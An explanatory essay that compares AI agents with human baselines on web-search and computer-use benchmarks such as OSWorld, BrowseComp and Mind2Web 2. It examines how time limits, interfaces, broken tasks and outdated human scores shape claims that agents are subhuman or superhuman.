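# Are AI agents judged fairly against humans on internet tasks?

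## What does it mean to compare an AI agent with a person on an online task?

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions in a loop, such as clicking, typing, searching or running code, until it finishes a task. Anthropic released an agent that operates a personal computer in October 2024, and OpenAI released one called Operator in January 2025. People have compared such agents with human users ever since, calling them incompetent when they botch an errand and superhuman when they exceed a published human score. One reply to the harsh verdicts is that people would also do poorly on the same tasks under the same conditions. Much depends on what "the same conditions" means, which is unclear even for an ordinary grocery order.

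In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) described giving Operator a picture of a 16-item shopping list. When he asked for the ticked items, Operator included five that had no tick, read the "(5)" beside bananas as 15, and left out the Cheerios. After Lee had it correct the list, it found the website of his nearest Harris Teeter supermarket without trouble and put 13 of the 16 items in the cart, missing the pineapple, the onions and the pasta sauce. A second attempt went worse. Operator lost its login partway through, and after Lee logged it back in, it began to report wrongly that some items were available only for pickup. Filling the cart took more than 30 minutes and several interventions. Lee ordered the same 16 items himself in under four minutes.

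That looks like an easy win for Lee, and on most ways of keeping score it is. But the size of the win depends on choices that nobody had to make explicit:

- The person. Lee was working from his own shopping template. Someone who had never bought groceries online might have needed far longer than four minutes (nobody timed such a person).
- The time allowed. Under a ten-minute limit, Operator's second attempt is a failure. Under a one-hour limit it ends with a full cart.
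- The tools and the help. If the rules forbid a human to step in, the second attempt ends at the logout.
- The scoring. Thirteen items out of 16 is 81 percent of the order. It is also an order without onions, and a strict scorer gives it nothing.

The half hour was not unusual for its time. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents could take tens of minutes over desktop tasks that people finish in a few, with most of the delay coming from the model planning and reviewing its own progress. The 2025 version of Operator is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, so Lee's experiment is more useful as an example of a comparison between an agent and a person than as evidence of what current agents can do.

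### The terms of a comparison

Researchers try to settle these choices in advance by building a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of a popular benchmark of that name, describes 361 tasks drawn from forums and tutorials. Most take fewer than ten clicks or text entries and occupy a person for a few minutes. In one, the agent gets a simulated computer with a slide presentation open and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

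The usual headline figure is the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent or a person completes in full. A partial score is the average share of a task's requirements that they meet, whether or not they finish. On Lee's first order, Operator would have a partial score of 81 percent and a success rate of zero. Success rates vary a lot with the wording and size of the task. *From Simple to Impossible* (2025), a test of agents on an online data task, reported an average success rate of 52 percent on simple, well-specified steps and zero when agents were told to download all the available data files.

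An agent's result also depends partly on its scaffold, the software that shows the model the screen or page, carries out its actions and stores its notes. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments from psychology, ran all four of its models in the same scaffold, an open-source program called Browser-Use. Each model had 30 minutes and could take at most five actions per step and 500 steps per task. Ten failed actions in a row ended the run. Changing those limits may well change the score, even if the model stays the same.

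A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark's tasks. The reference group is the people who serve as the standard, whether typical users, trained testers, experts or paid professionals. Baselines vary in quality. *CogArena* took its baselines from earlier studies, one with 195 participants. The experiments in those studies differed in places from the versions the agents saw, and *CogArena* flags one baseline as probably too lenient. An agent can be called "superhuman" for beating a lenient baseline, so loose comparisons can favor agents as well as disadvantage them. The remedy is matched conditions, meaning that people and agents get the same instructions, information, tools, time and number of attempts.

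Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a person or system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on one occasion under particular constraints. A tired shopper who forgets the onions is still able to buy onions. A large part of the dispute is whether Operator's failures should also be treated as lapses in performance rather than a lack of competence.

### The claim and its popular forms

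The verdicts that provoke the claim that agents are judged unfairly often concern very simple tasks. *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, tested computer-using agents on games such as the word puzzle Wordle, where a player has to notice tiles changing colour, work out what the colours mean and type the next guess. *AGI Is Coming… Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle* (2025), another paper from the same spring, conveys the tone of such verdicts in its title. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system with the breadth of human ability. Defenders of the agents answer that people fail at plenty of simple tasks too, and nobody concludes that people lack intelligence.

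No single author seems to have originated this answer, and a version of it is older than the field of AI. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) discusses a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society in which the mathematician Alan Turing said that "fair play must be given to the machine" in any test of its intelligence. Turing was answering critics who concluded, from the premise that machines cannot do certain things, that humans can do things machines cannot. That conclusion does not follow, because a machine's failure is not evidence that a person would succeed, so the person has to be tested too.

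Turing made the better-known statement three years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering an objection from mathematical logic that any given machine must answer some questions wrongly or not at all, and that a human who knows this may feel superior. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and added, "We too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pleasure in a machine's errors. People now quote the line in defence of chatbots that miscount letters, but Turing was addressing a narrower point, a theorem about what machines can ever answer, and he offered no data on how often people go wrong.

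Recent versions are mostly comic or polemical. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, has Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, examine human beings the way critics examine AI. One man fails to see that two things weighing a pound each weigh the same. Iblis asks a woman with a doctorate to draw Europe freehand, without books. God pleads that humans have a working memory of about seven items and would do better with a scratchpad. The joke works partly because Iblis takes away the paper and atlas that a person would normally use. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, makes the case directly. He writes that critics complain that AI output varies from one run to the next, but that a hundred security experts would assess the same system in a hundred ways, and a single expert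 would assess it differently a few months later.

None of these writers gave people the tasks that agents had failed. They show that people make mistakes, which no one denied, but not whether people would fail at the particular things agents get wrong. They also treat at least three different claims as one, though each could be true while the others are false.

### People at their usual computer

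The plainest reading of the claim is that people would fail the same tasks at their usual computer, with their own browser, search engine and habits. Lee successfully placed his order at a computer, which is a small piece of evidence against this, from one practised shopper on one task.

In a proper test, researchers give a benchmark's tasks to people from a stated reference group and count how many they complete. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on desktop and mobile systems, sets out sensible rules for this. People should start from the same state as the agents, and researchers should use the same automatic check on the end state. They should also record how long people take and where people find an instruction ambiguous. If the simulated computer crashes or the checking program breaks, they should exclude the run from the comparison. Researchers have measured people on web searches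 and on everyday software, with very different results.

Supporting the claim that people fail where agents fail would require a task-by-task record, because average scores don't show whether both fail the same tasks. If agents and people each fail 40 tasks out of a hundred, their failures could coincide exactly or not overlap at all. There is reason to expect a poor overlap. According to *OS-Omni*, people cope well with small changes in layout, pop-up windows and unsaved files but may be slow at repetitive data entry, while agents can be efficient on simple screens with an explicit goal but remain brittle when a screen is dense or a task requires them to keep track of something for a long time.

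If people and agents failed the same tasks, some of that overlap would show only that the tasks were broken, because people fail a broken task as reliably as any agent does. Epoch AI estimated that about 10 percent of OSWorld's tasks contain errors serious enough to make them invalid, and that many more have moderately ambiguous instructions.

"Usual computer" has also become ambiguous, because the tools people normally use may now include AI. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which describes itself as the first direct comparison of human and agent workers across several kinds of job skill, examined how people actually did the work. PPC Land reports that 24.5 percent of the human workflows in the study involved one or more AI tools. Researchers who ban these tools are no longer measuring people as they normally work, but allowing them makes the human result partly a measure of AI.

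### People confined to the agent's view and controls

A different claim is that people would fail if they had to work the way an agent does. *AGI Is Coming… Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle* describes how the OpenAI model behind Operator works. The model receives a screenshot, uses its previous steps to reason about what to do next, and then clicks at a pair of coordinates, scrolls or types. Then it gets another screenshot. Other agents work from text. *WebCanvas* (2024), a benchmark that runs on live websites, uses the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's elements in which a search box might appear as "[1] input 'search'". According to the paper, this outline can miss information that a screenshot would catch. A person working in these ways could not watch a page load or see the cursor move, and would find it tedious to buy pasta sauce by giving coordinates from a series of still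 pictures.

This idea also has a precedent in Turing. He granted that his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, might be unfair to the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine "would clearly make a very poor showing" and slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) finds a similar idea in a chess game that Turing proposed in 1948, which it interprets as a case of people approximating a machine when the task constrains them tightly enough. The computing magazine cs4fn describes an imaginary future test, set by machines, in which a human has to convince them that he or she is the AI. All three examples are about imitation, though, and failing to pass for a machine doesn't bear on the claim, whereas failing to buy groceries through a machine's controls does.

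An experiment could test this by having the same people do comparable tasks both on an ordinary screen and through the scaffold, with half of them starting on each. The drop in performance between the two conditions would show how much the scaffold's view and controls hinder people. If people fall to the agents' level, the interface explains much of what agents get wrong. If they complain and slow down but still finish, the explanation lies in the model.

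People given an agent's controls would need a training period for the comparison to be fair, because developers train agents on coordinates and text outlines, while a person in the first hour of using them is a beginner. The agent's controls can also help with some tasks. Epoch AI found that about 15 percent of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, the text window for typing commands to a computer, and that an agent can do another 30 percent largely by writing short programs instead of clicking. Many people would do badly under those conditions simply because they cannot program, but that would not excuse the agent's failures on other tasks.

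Even a clear result here would be evidence only about competence. It might show that a model could do the task with a better view of the page, but Lee would still have been short of onions.

### People against an expert standard

Another claim is that most people fall short of the standard that critics set for AI. It comes up most often in arguments over AGI. Some definitions require a system to do anything that any human can do. That is far above the ordinary human level, since no single person has the combined abilities of the best mathematician, translator and programmer. Opponents of such definitions say that any sensible account of general intelligence has to include the average adult, or it excludes nearly all the examples we have.

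A fair objection to using the average adult as the standard is that much of what people hope for or fear from AGI, such as new science, depends on things few humans can do. Meeting that standard would therefore tell us little about when to expect these developments. A compromise is to use an average person who has had suitable training, say a month. Most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, but most could learn to play passably, and it seems reasonable to expect as much of a general intelligence.

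The relevant evidence is the spread of human scores: how typical users, trained testers and experts each do on the same tasks, and what share of each group would clear the bar. For a high enough bar the claim is bound to be true, because being better than most people is roughly what makes someone an expert. What needs showing is that a given critic really is using an expert bar, and has no good reason to. Lee was not using one. He compared Operator with his own four minutes at a supermarket website, and the fact that most people cannot prove theorems is no defence against that. Someone who wants an agent to replace a tax accountant, on the other hand, *is* using an expert bar and is right to, however few of us could meet it. (Whether people also judge a machine more harshly than a human for the very same mistake is a matter for psychology experiments, and no benchmark score can answer it.)

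## How well do people find hard-to-find facts on the web?

People fail to answer most of the hardest search questions that researchers have written for agents, even with two hours for each question. On an easier set, they answer more than nine in ten correctly. So the claim that people would fail too is true of only some web searches, and much of the difference depends on how the question is constructed.

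### Questions written backwards

The best-known set of hard questions is OpenAI's BrowseComp (Wei et al., 2025), which has 1,266 questions, each with a single short answer. The question writers started from an answer, such as the title of a research paper, and wrote clues that fitted only that answer. One example asks for a paper presented between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Confirming the right title takes a few minutes, but finding it is hard because there are thousands of papers to consider and no web page sorts them by where their first and fourth authors went to college.

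Wei and colleagues tested people on 1,255 of the questions. The question writers had checked their drafts against AI models of the time, so the set was meant to be hard for agents from the start. The testers came from the same group of trainers who had written the questions, but nobody attempted their own. They had a web browser but no AI assistants, and they could give up on a question after two hours. They gave up on 888 questions, or 71 percent. They believed they had solved the other 367, or 29 percent, which is the figure people usually quote. Only 317 of those answers matched the reference answer, so the testers got about 25 percent of the questions right.

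These testers also had an advantage, because they had written questions of this kind and knew the tricks. Deep Research, OpenAI's search agent of that spring, scored about 52 percent, although OpenAI had trained it on data meant to make it good at such questions. Newer agents have scored much higher. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites reported scores of 84.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 83.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. Anyone who calls an agent incompetent for missing a BrowseComp question holds it to a standard that most of the question-writers could not meet.

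### How much of the score is memory

A model can score well on a search benchmark without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by removing the models' tools, so that they had to answer from what they had learned in training. Given four tries at each BrowseComp question, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5 percent of them correctly at least once.

A second test kept a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer from the library it searched. On average, the share of questions the models answered correctly at least once in four tries fell to 6.2 percent, from 26.1 percent with no search at all. A sensible searcher who found nothing useful would have fallen back on a best guess. The researchers also found that, for every model they examined, the starting idea for more than half of the queries came from the model itself rather than from a search result.

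The models often guess first and then look for confirmation. That is a fair way to search, and a person who happened to remember the EMNLP paper would do the same. But few people know where conference authors studied, so when an agent beats a person on BrowseComp, the result reflects differences in both knowledge and searching. Someone who only wants the answer can ignore this, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether agents can find out *new* things.

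*LiveBrowseComp* tries to measure search ability alone, using 335 new questions. Each depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the set, such as a minor film release, a sports result or a software vulnerability. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. Each model scored 14 to 36 points lower than it did on BrowseComp (the paper's summary gives 25 to 40).

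To check that the new questions were not simply harder, the researchers gave questions from both sets to people who had not helped write the new ones. These testers could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, and took about as long on both sets. The paper does not report how many people took part, so it is hard to know how reliable these figures are, but the 30 percent is close to the share that OpenAI's trainers solved.

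Agents and people are much closer together on the new questions. Eight of the 11 models scored above the human score of 31 percent, and the best, GPT-5.4, was 12 points ahead. The agents might have done better with a different scaffold. *LiveBrowseComp* ran every model in the same simple scaffold, without the techniques that many commercial agents use to condense old notes as a search grows long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 61.4 percent on BrowseComp in that scaffold, 22 points below its reported score.

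### Thirty minutes in Korean

K-BrowseComp applies the same idea to Korean sources. One of its questions takes several steps, none of them difficult, but each depends on the one before. The searcher starts with item 29 in the Korean-language section of a mock university entrance exam from June 2018, finds out which work the item discusses, identifies the poet, finds the tenth collection the poet published while alive, and gives the title of its thirteenth poem.

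Lee and colleagues drew 60 questions at random, 30 written by people and 30 written by an AI agent. Four native Korean speakers divided the questions among themselves, and each question was attempted once, by one person. They had 30 minutes per question and could use any search engine but no AI chatbots. They answered nine questions correctly and seven incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44 without an answer to submit. GPT-5.5, with a budget of ten searches per question, answered 26 of the same 60 correctly.

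The people gave few wrong answers, mostly because they gave few answers at all. They submitted 16, of which 56 percent were right, while GPT-5.5 submitted 50, of which 52 percent were right. The people and the model were therefore about equally reliable when they answered, and the model won because it answered far more often. The scoring helped the model a little, because a wrong answer was penalized no more than a blank. For a person relying on the answers, 24 confident errors could well be worse than ten blanks and a few more hours of work.

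On the half of the sample written by people, the human testers answered one of 30 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 15. On the machine-written half, which the researchers had limited to questions that two smaller AI models failed, the testers answered eight of 30 and GPT-5.5 answered 11. The samples are too small for the exact figures to mean much, but people did better on the half where the model did worse, which suggests that two sets of questions can be equally hard for people without being equally hard for agents. This weakens an argument in *LiveBrowseComp*. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that models did worse on recent facts because they could not answer from memory, on the ground that people found both of its sets equally hard. The lack of memorized answers is probably still the main cause, given how badly the models did without tools, but recent pages may also be missing from the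 single search service that all the agents used.

### An inference from the answer key

The worst human result comes from tasks that ask for a collection of facts. *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025) has 302 of these tasks. An example in the instructions for generating them asks which winner of a science Nobel prize between 2019 and 2024 published the most papers in the five years before the award. It also asks for the person's institution, the number of papers, the title of the most cited one and the first sentence of its abstract.

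Five people with university degrees attempted a sample of 50 tasks, and none of them completed any. They had 12 minutes for each task, a limit the researchers chose because the agents typically took about as long. But the sample was unusual. It contained ten tasks from each of five difficulty levels, and four of those levels consisted entirely of tasks that no agent had completed. The agents' success rate was therefore also zero on 40 of the 50 tasks. Over the full set of 302 tasks, the best agent completed 10.3 percent.

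The same paper puts human performance without a time limit "very close to 100%". Nobody measured this. The argument is that people produced all the reference answers, so people can do the tasks. But the people who produced the answers worked under much kinder conditions than someone solving a task fresh:

- They received the task already divided into steps, and could reword or merge the steps if the search went badly.
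- A session usually lasted one to two hours.
- Two teams of reviewers checked each answer and sent back comments, and the annotator revised it, in most cases no more than twice.
- A further reviewer threw out anything that still fell short.

An answer key always scores 100 percent against itself. The team's evidence shows that people can do the tasks when they have time, guidance and a chance to correct their mistakes, but not how often they would succeed with only the original instruction and one submission. The rounds of revision suggest that a fair number of first attempts contained errors. People also supplied every answer in BrowseComp, yet colleagues who tried the questions without knowing the answers got only a quarter right.

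### Searches that people usually finish

People did much better on GAIA, a set of 466 questions that Mialon and colleagues released in 2023. Human testers answered 92 percent correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools, the leading model of the day, answered 15 percent correctly. One question is how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, with a note that Wikipedia may be used. Unlike a BrowseComp question, it names its subject, so the searcher knows which page to open first and then mostly has to read and count carefully.

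The 92 percent human score comes from when the researchers checked their questions. Two new people tried each one, and where the answers disagreed, the researchers repaired the question or dropped it. The score covers only the questions they kept, which raises it somewhat, since a question that confuses a tester is more likely to be dropped. But they would have had to drop a great many questions for this to explain most of the difference between 92 percent and the results on BrowseComp. Agents have since closed a good part of the gap with people. OpenAI reported 67 percent for Deep Research on the same benchmark in February 2025.

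*Mind2Web 2* (2025) falls between the two extremes. Its 130 tasks resemble real errands, such as finding five pieces of furniture that meet a list of requirements and fit a budget, with a link to support each claim. Seven people attempted 30 of the tasks, with three people assigned to each. They could stop after an hour, or earlier if they saw no clear way to finish. They completed 54 percent and scored 79 percent with partial credit. The best agent, OpenAI's Deep Research, completed 28 percent and scored 54 percent with partial credit. It averaged 8 minutes per task, compared with 18 for the humans. The agents attempted 120 tasks, including those 30, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap in completion.

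This is evidence against the claim that people would fail too. People completed about twice as many of these tasks as the agents of mid-2025 did, though today's agents may well do better. The study also gives another reason to doubt the near-perfect figure in *VeriWeb*. At least two experienced validators had to complete each task before it could enter *Mind2Web 2*, yet other people then failed on 46 percent of their attempts.

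The human tests differ in nearly every condition that could affect the score:

| Benchmark | Testers | Time and stopping rule | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Question-writers, on one another's questions | Could give up after 2 hours | 25% | 84% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | Annotators new to the questions | Had to spend 2 hours before giving up | 31% | 28–43% (11 models, 2026) |
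| K-BrowseComp | Four native Korean speakers | 30 minutes | 15% | 43% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| *VeriWeb* | Five university graduates | 12 minutes | 0% | Up to 10% (2025, full set) |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Seven people, three to a task | Could stop after an hour, or when stuck | 54% | 28% (2025, larger set) |
| GAIA | People checking the questions | Not a timed test | 92% | 67% (early 2025) |

### Time, persistence and skill

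People fail at two kinds of search. One is the backwards question, which gives clues to a thing but no way to look it up. The other is the long list of requirements, which takes dozens of easy steps. People seem to fail at the two kinds for different reasons.

The time people are given strongly affects how many backwards questions they solve. The best evidence comes from *LiveBrowseComp*, which gave three people half an hour each with every candidate question and discarded any that at least one of them solved. Other people, who had to keep going for at least two hours, solved 31 percent of the remaining questions. With a half-hour limit, the human score would have been near zero, and a reader might have concluded that people cannot answer these questions at all. The Korean result probably reflects its time limit in the same way, since 44 of its 51 failures were unfinished searches.

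Agents are fast, and short time limits are reasonable if the aim is to compare speed, but results under those limits are a poor guide to what people can find.

A second problem with allowing more time is that people give up. OpenAI's trainers abandoned 71 percent of their questions once the rules allowed it, and it is unclear how many had run out of ideas and how many were fed up. Someone could find the EMNLP paper by checking every paper from those years, one author at a time, which would take days but almost no ingenuity. Hardly anyone would do that for the roughly $9.60 an hour that the annotators and checkers of *LiveBrowseComp* earned, particularly since an hourly wage pays the same whether or not the search succeeds. An experiment could separate persistence from ability by paying well for each correct answer and letting people continue as long as they liked. None of these studies did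 so, and 25 to 31 percent is best read as what moderately motivated people achieve in an afternoon.

Neither explanation applies to *Mind2Web 2*. The testers had an hour, and the slowest of the 30 tasks took 44 minutes. Their most common mistake was giving answers that broke a stated requirement. One person listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. On a task about finding news articles that met several detailed conditions, all the human testers overlooked something, while most of the agents read the conditions correctly. Over the whole sample, OpenAI's Deep Research broke stated requirements less often than people did, but it did worse in other ways, mainly by leaving things out.

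Small lapses add up quickly on tasks like these. A person who knew the tasks well checked 720 separate points in agents' answers for the researchers and got 27 wrong, a little under 4 percent. The tasks have 34 such points on average. A searcher who ran the same 4 percent risk on each point, independently, would have only about a 27 percent chance of getting all 34 right. This is only an illustration, since searching is a different job from checking and the points are not really independent, but it shows how a careful person can know how to do every part of a task and still usually fail the whole.

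Three people attempted each task, which allows a rough test of whether they failed through lapses or through inability. If the 46 percent of attempts that failed had been spread randomly across tasks, all three people would have failed on about 10 percent of the tasks, but they did so on 17 percent. So a few tasks were hard for everyone, but on most tasks one person's failure did little to predict whether another would succeed. This suggests that people failed more through lapses than through inability.

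By the same calculation, Deep Research, the best agent, would have failed all three attempts on about 37 percent of tasks if its failures were random, but it failed all three on 60 percent. Three runs of one system are more alike than three different people, which explains some of the difference. Still, an agent that failed one of these tasks was likely to fail it again, so asking it a second time would have helped a user much less than asking a second person.

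How much skill matters is the least settled point. None of the studies compared trained searchers, such as reference librarians or investigative journalists, with ordinary users on the same questions. The testers were mostly graduates, professional annotators or experienced question-writers, and the Korean testers searched in their own language, so unfamiliarity with the web cannot explain the low scores. *LiveBrowseComp* accepted question-writers only if they could solve at least two out of ten BrowseComp questions, spending two hours or more on each before giving up. This requirement suggests that ability varies, since it would be pointless if everybody could meet it, and that the researchers expected even capable people to solve few questions of this kind.

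## How well do people operate websites and desktop software?

In studies, people complete between about 70 percent and nearly all of short tasks on websites and desktop software. They complete about one in ten long tasks that run across several websites. Unlike in web search, people usually know what the result should look like, and the difficulty is working out which menus and buttons will produce it.

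### Students at an unfamiliar desktop

The most widely quoted human score comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a free alternative to Windows. (Most later tests use 361, leaving out eight tasks that need Google Drive.) In a typical task, a picture is open in GIMP, an image editor, and the user must fill the background layer with green and leave the object alone, which takes six steps. A much longer task, at 104 steps, is to mark a set of multiple-choice English exams and enter the detailed scores in a spreadsheet. When the user finishes, a script checks only the result on the computer, for instance whether Amazon's cookies are gone, and not how the user got there.

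The human testers were computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or the software before. Their median time was 112 seconds per task, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. They completed 72.36 percent of the tasks, which is exactly 267 out of 369. Their score on tasks involving several programs also matches a whole number of tasks, 74 out of 101, so the figures probably reflect one attempt per task. Xie and colleagues do not say how many students took part.

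The best agent tested, based on GPT-4, completed 12.24 percent of the tasks and failed about 324. The students failed 102. Even if the agent failed all of those 102, it also failed more than 220 tasks that a student completed. So the claim that people would fail too was mostly wrong for the agents of 2024 on this benchmark.

The students scored between 70 and 75 percent on every type of software, but GPT-4's scores varied more. It scored 27 percent on GIMP and the code editor VS Code, and only 3 percent on tasks that involved several programs.

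### Why the students failed a quarter of the tasks

Nobody recorded why the students failed. Epoch AI, which later checked every task, assumes the causes were a mixture of ambiguous instructions, broken tasks and too little motivation for the harder ones. Its audit gives a sense of how much the first two causes might explain.

One ambiguous task begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. It is also unclear which box is first, because two of the slides involved have several boxes grouped together. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning. The reviewers noticed that whichever of them knew more about the usual conventions for slides, images or code was less likely to find an instruction hopeless. Students new to the software would often have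 lacked this knowledge.

People completed 72 percent of the tasks, so ambiguous wording misled them on at most 28 percent. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects no more than 28 percent of tasks, but the share could be higher, because a person can pass an ambiguous task by guessing right.

Separately, roughly 10 percent of the tasks, or about 37 of 369, have serious errors, so a student who does one properly still fails it. One task is to find cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also checks that the pickup and return times are both noon, which isn't in the instructions. Another task has the wrong number in its answer key. If the students failed all of the broken tasks, these would account for about a third of their failures.

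That is a rough guide at best. Epoch AI audited a version that had already been through a round of repairs, so the version the students took probably had more errors. But some errors make a task easier. In one task, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, and the script accepts any reduction in zoom, even to an unreadable 10 percent.

Thirty of the original tasks were meant to be impossible, and the right response was to say so. But a few of them turned out to be possible. For example, the designers had assumed that nobody could change the background of VS Code, and later discovered an add-on that does it. A student who used the add-on to complete the task would have been marked as failing.

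Unfamiliar software probably explains many of the long completion times, as Epoch AI suggests. It seems to explain fewer of the failures, because the students did about as well in GIMP and VS Code (73 percent) as in everyday programs such as the Chrome browser (71 percent). Vague instructions and faulty scripts fit this even spread better, since they could affect tasks in any program. This is weak evidence, though, because a computer science student may well find a code editor easier than an email program.

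Being able to use a terminal or write a short program has little to do with why the students failed, but it affects the agents' scores. One task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would probably copy and paste or look for the right spreadsheet function, while an agent can write a few lines of Python, and either result passes the grading script. On the official leaderboard, agents that could run code scored considerably higher than those limited to the graphical interface.

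### A human score from 2024

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 leading agents had exceeded 85 percent on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing the human baseline". The baseline it cites is the students' 72.36 percent, but the students never took OSWorld-Verified, which is a repaired version of the test they took.

XLANG Lab, the group behind the original benchmark, describes the repairs in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people spent roughly two months working through more than 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checking scripts and reworded tasks only when it had to. But Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the instructions, and that about 10 percent of them changed again in the following months.

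Nobody seems to have retested people on the corrected tasks. XLANG Lab reported no new human test with the release, and took its figure of about 72 percent "from our original study". It used that figure to calculate that the best agent then, which scored 60.76 percent, had reached 84.4 percent of human capability. A year later, Pillai and colleagues still used the same human score. The claim that agents are above human level therefore rests on comparing agents' scores on the corrected tasks with students' scores from before the corrections.

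Whether this matters depends on how many more tasks the students would have passed after the repairs. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a score of 86.2 percent for an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. To match that score, the students would have had to pass about half of the 102 tasks they failed.

Many of the repairs could not have helped the students. Websites had changed their layouts, removed features or begun to block automated visitors since the benchmark came out, and fixing those tasks only restored the conditions the students had worked under. Other repairs would have helped. Some scripts had rejected spreadsheet formulas that did the same thing as the answer key but were written differently. Another script checked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but did not allow for both ways of treating the empty line between them. A gain of 14 points for the students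 would be large but possible, and it is hard to say whether they could have achieved it because the announcement does not give the number of repairs of each kind.

A few people could redo the whole set of tasks in a week, since most take a couple of minutes.

The agents' lead does not seem to come only from writing programs. The agent in *Qwen-CUA* sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard, although it could presumably open a terminal on the screen, as a person could. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, helped develop this agent and so had an interest in the result. But the same paper reports 83.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7 percent for GPT-5.5, which come from other developers and scored higher than the students.

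Practice also differed. The developers of the Alibaba agent built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks to train it on, while the students were using the programs for the first time. The evidence supports a fairly modest claim, that the best agents of mid-2026 complete more of the repaired tasks than newcomers completed of the original ones. Nobody has tested whether they beat someone who uses the same programs every day. There may also be little room left in which to find out. If about 10 percent of the tasks are still invalid, even a perfect user would score only a little over 90 percent, and differences near the top would depend partly on who guesses what the scripts are looking for. (Agents complete a far smaller share of OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks.)

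### Other tests of short tasks

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, such as an online shop and a site where programmers store code. *WebArena* (2023) reports that people completed 78.24 percent of tasks and GPT-4 completed 14.41 percent. No whole number of tasks out of 812 gives 78.24 percent, so the human figure must come from a sample or from an average over several attempts. Xie and colleagues later tested people on 100 WebArena tasks, using the same method as for their own tasks. People completed 88 percent, about ten points more than in the earlier test, with a median time of 35 seconds.

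*WebATLAS* (2025) cites the 78 percent as a sign that many of the tasks cannot be done. Some of the tasks and answers probably were faulty, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a later release, WebArena-Verified, whose makers audited both. But if 22 percent of the tasks were impossible, a random sample of 100 would very rarely contain 88 that people could complete. At least some of the failures in the first test were probably ordinary human mistakes. Treating the human score as the limit of what is possible wrongly counts those mistakes as faults in the tasks.

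The human score for Windows comes from one person. *Windows AgentArena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had a casual Windows user attempt 154 tasks without help from the internet or anyone else. The user completed 74.5 percent, while the researchers' own agent completed 19.5 percent. The user worked for about an hour and a half over five sittings, or roughly 35 seconds per task, which left little time to explore unfamiliar menus.

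This user did best on simple Windows utilities such as the clock and calculator, scoring 92 percent, and worst on the video player VLC, scoring 43 percent. The VLC tasks include raising the maximum volume to 200 percent and removing the traffic cone from the opening screen. Few people would know how to do these things, and most would look them up. About two-thirds of the Windows tasks are adapted from OSWorld tasks, many of which came from help forums and how-to guides, where people go when they are stuck. Banning internet access therefore kept the user from solving such problems the way people usually do. An agent may have read the same forums in training and could still use what it learned under the ban.

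The procedure may also have helped the user. After each failure, the researchers showed the user a correct solution and asked for another attempt so they could count the steps. The second attempt did not change the score, but several tasks appear almost word for word for both Chrome and Edge, so the user could have applied what they learned in one browser to the other.

The researchers corrected and reworded OSWorld tasks as they adapted them, so the Windows score is also weak evidence of how well people would do on OSWorld-Verified. The score of 74.5 percent doesn't suggest that the repairs raised human scores much. But it comes from one hurried person without internet access, so it isn't conclusive.

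People come closest to a perfect score on *WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a set of just over 50 small browser challenges. The researchers recruited 20 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only those who described themselves as good at using the web. Participants received £18 each, took about 80 minutes on average to finish, and completed 95.7 percent of the challenges. Several had perfect scores. The researchers mention no ban on outside help. The best agent, a product from the researchers' own company, completed 43.1 percent.

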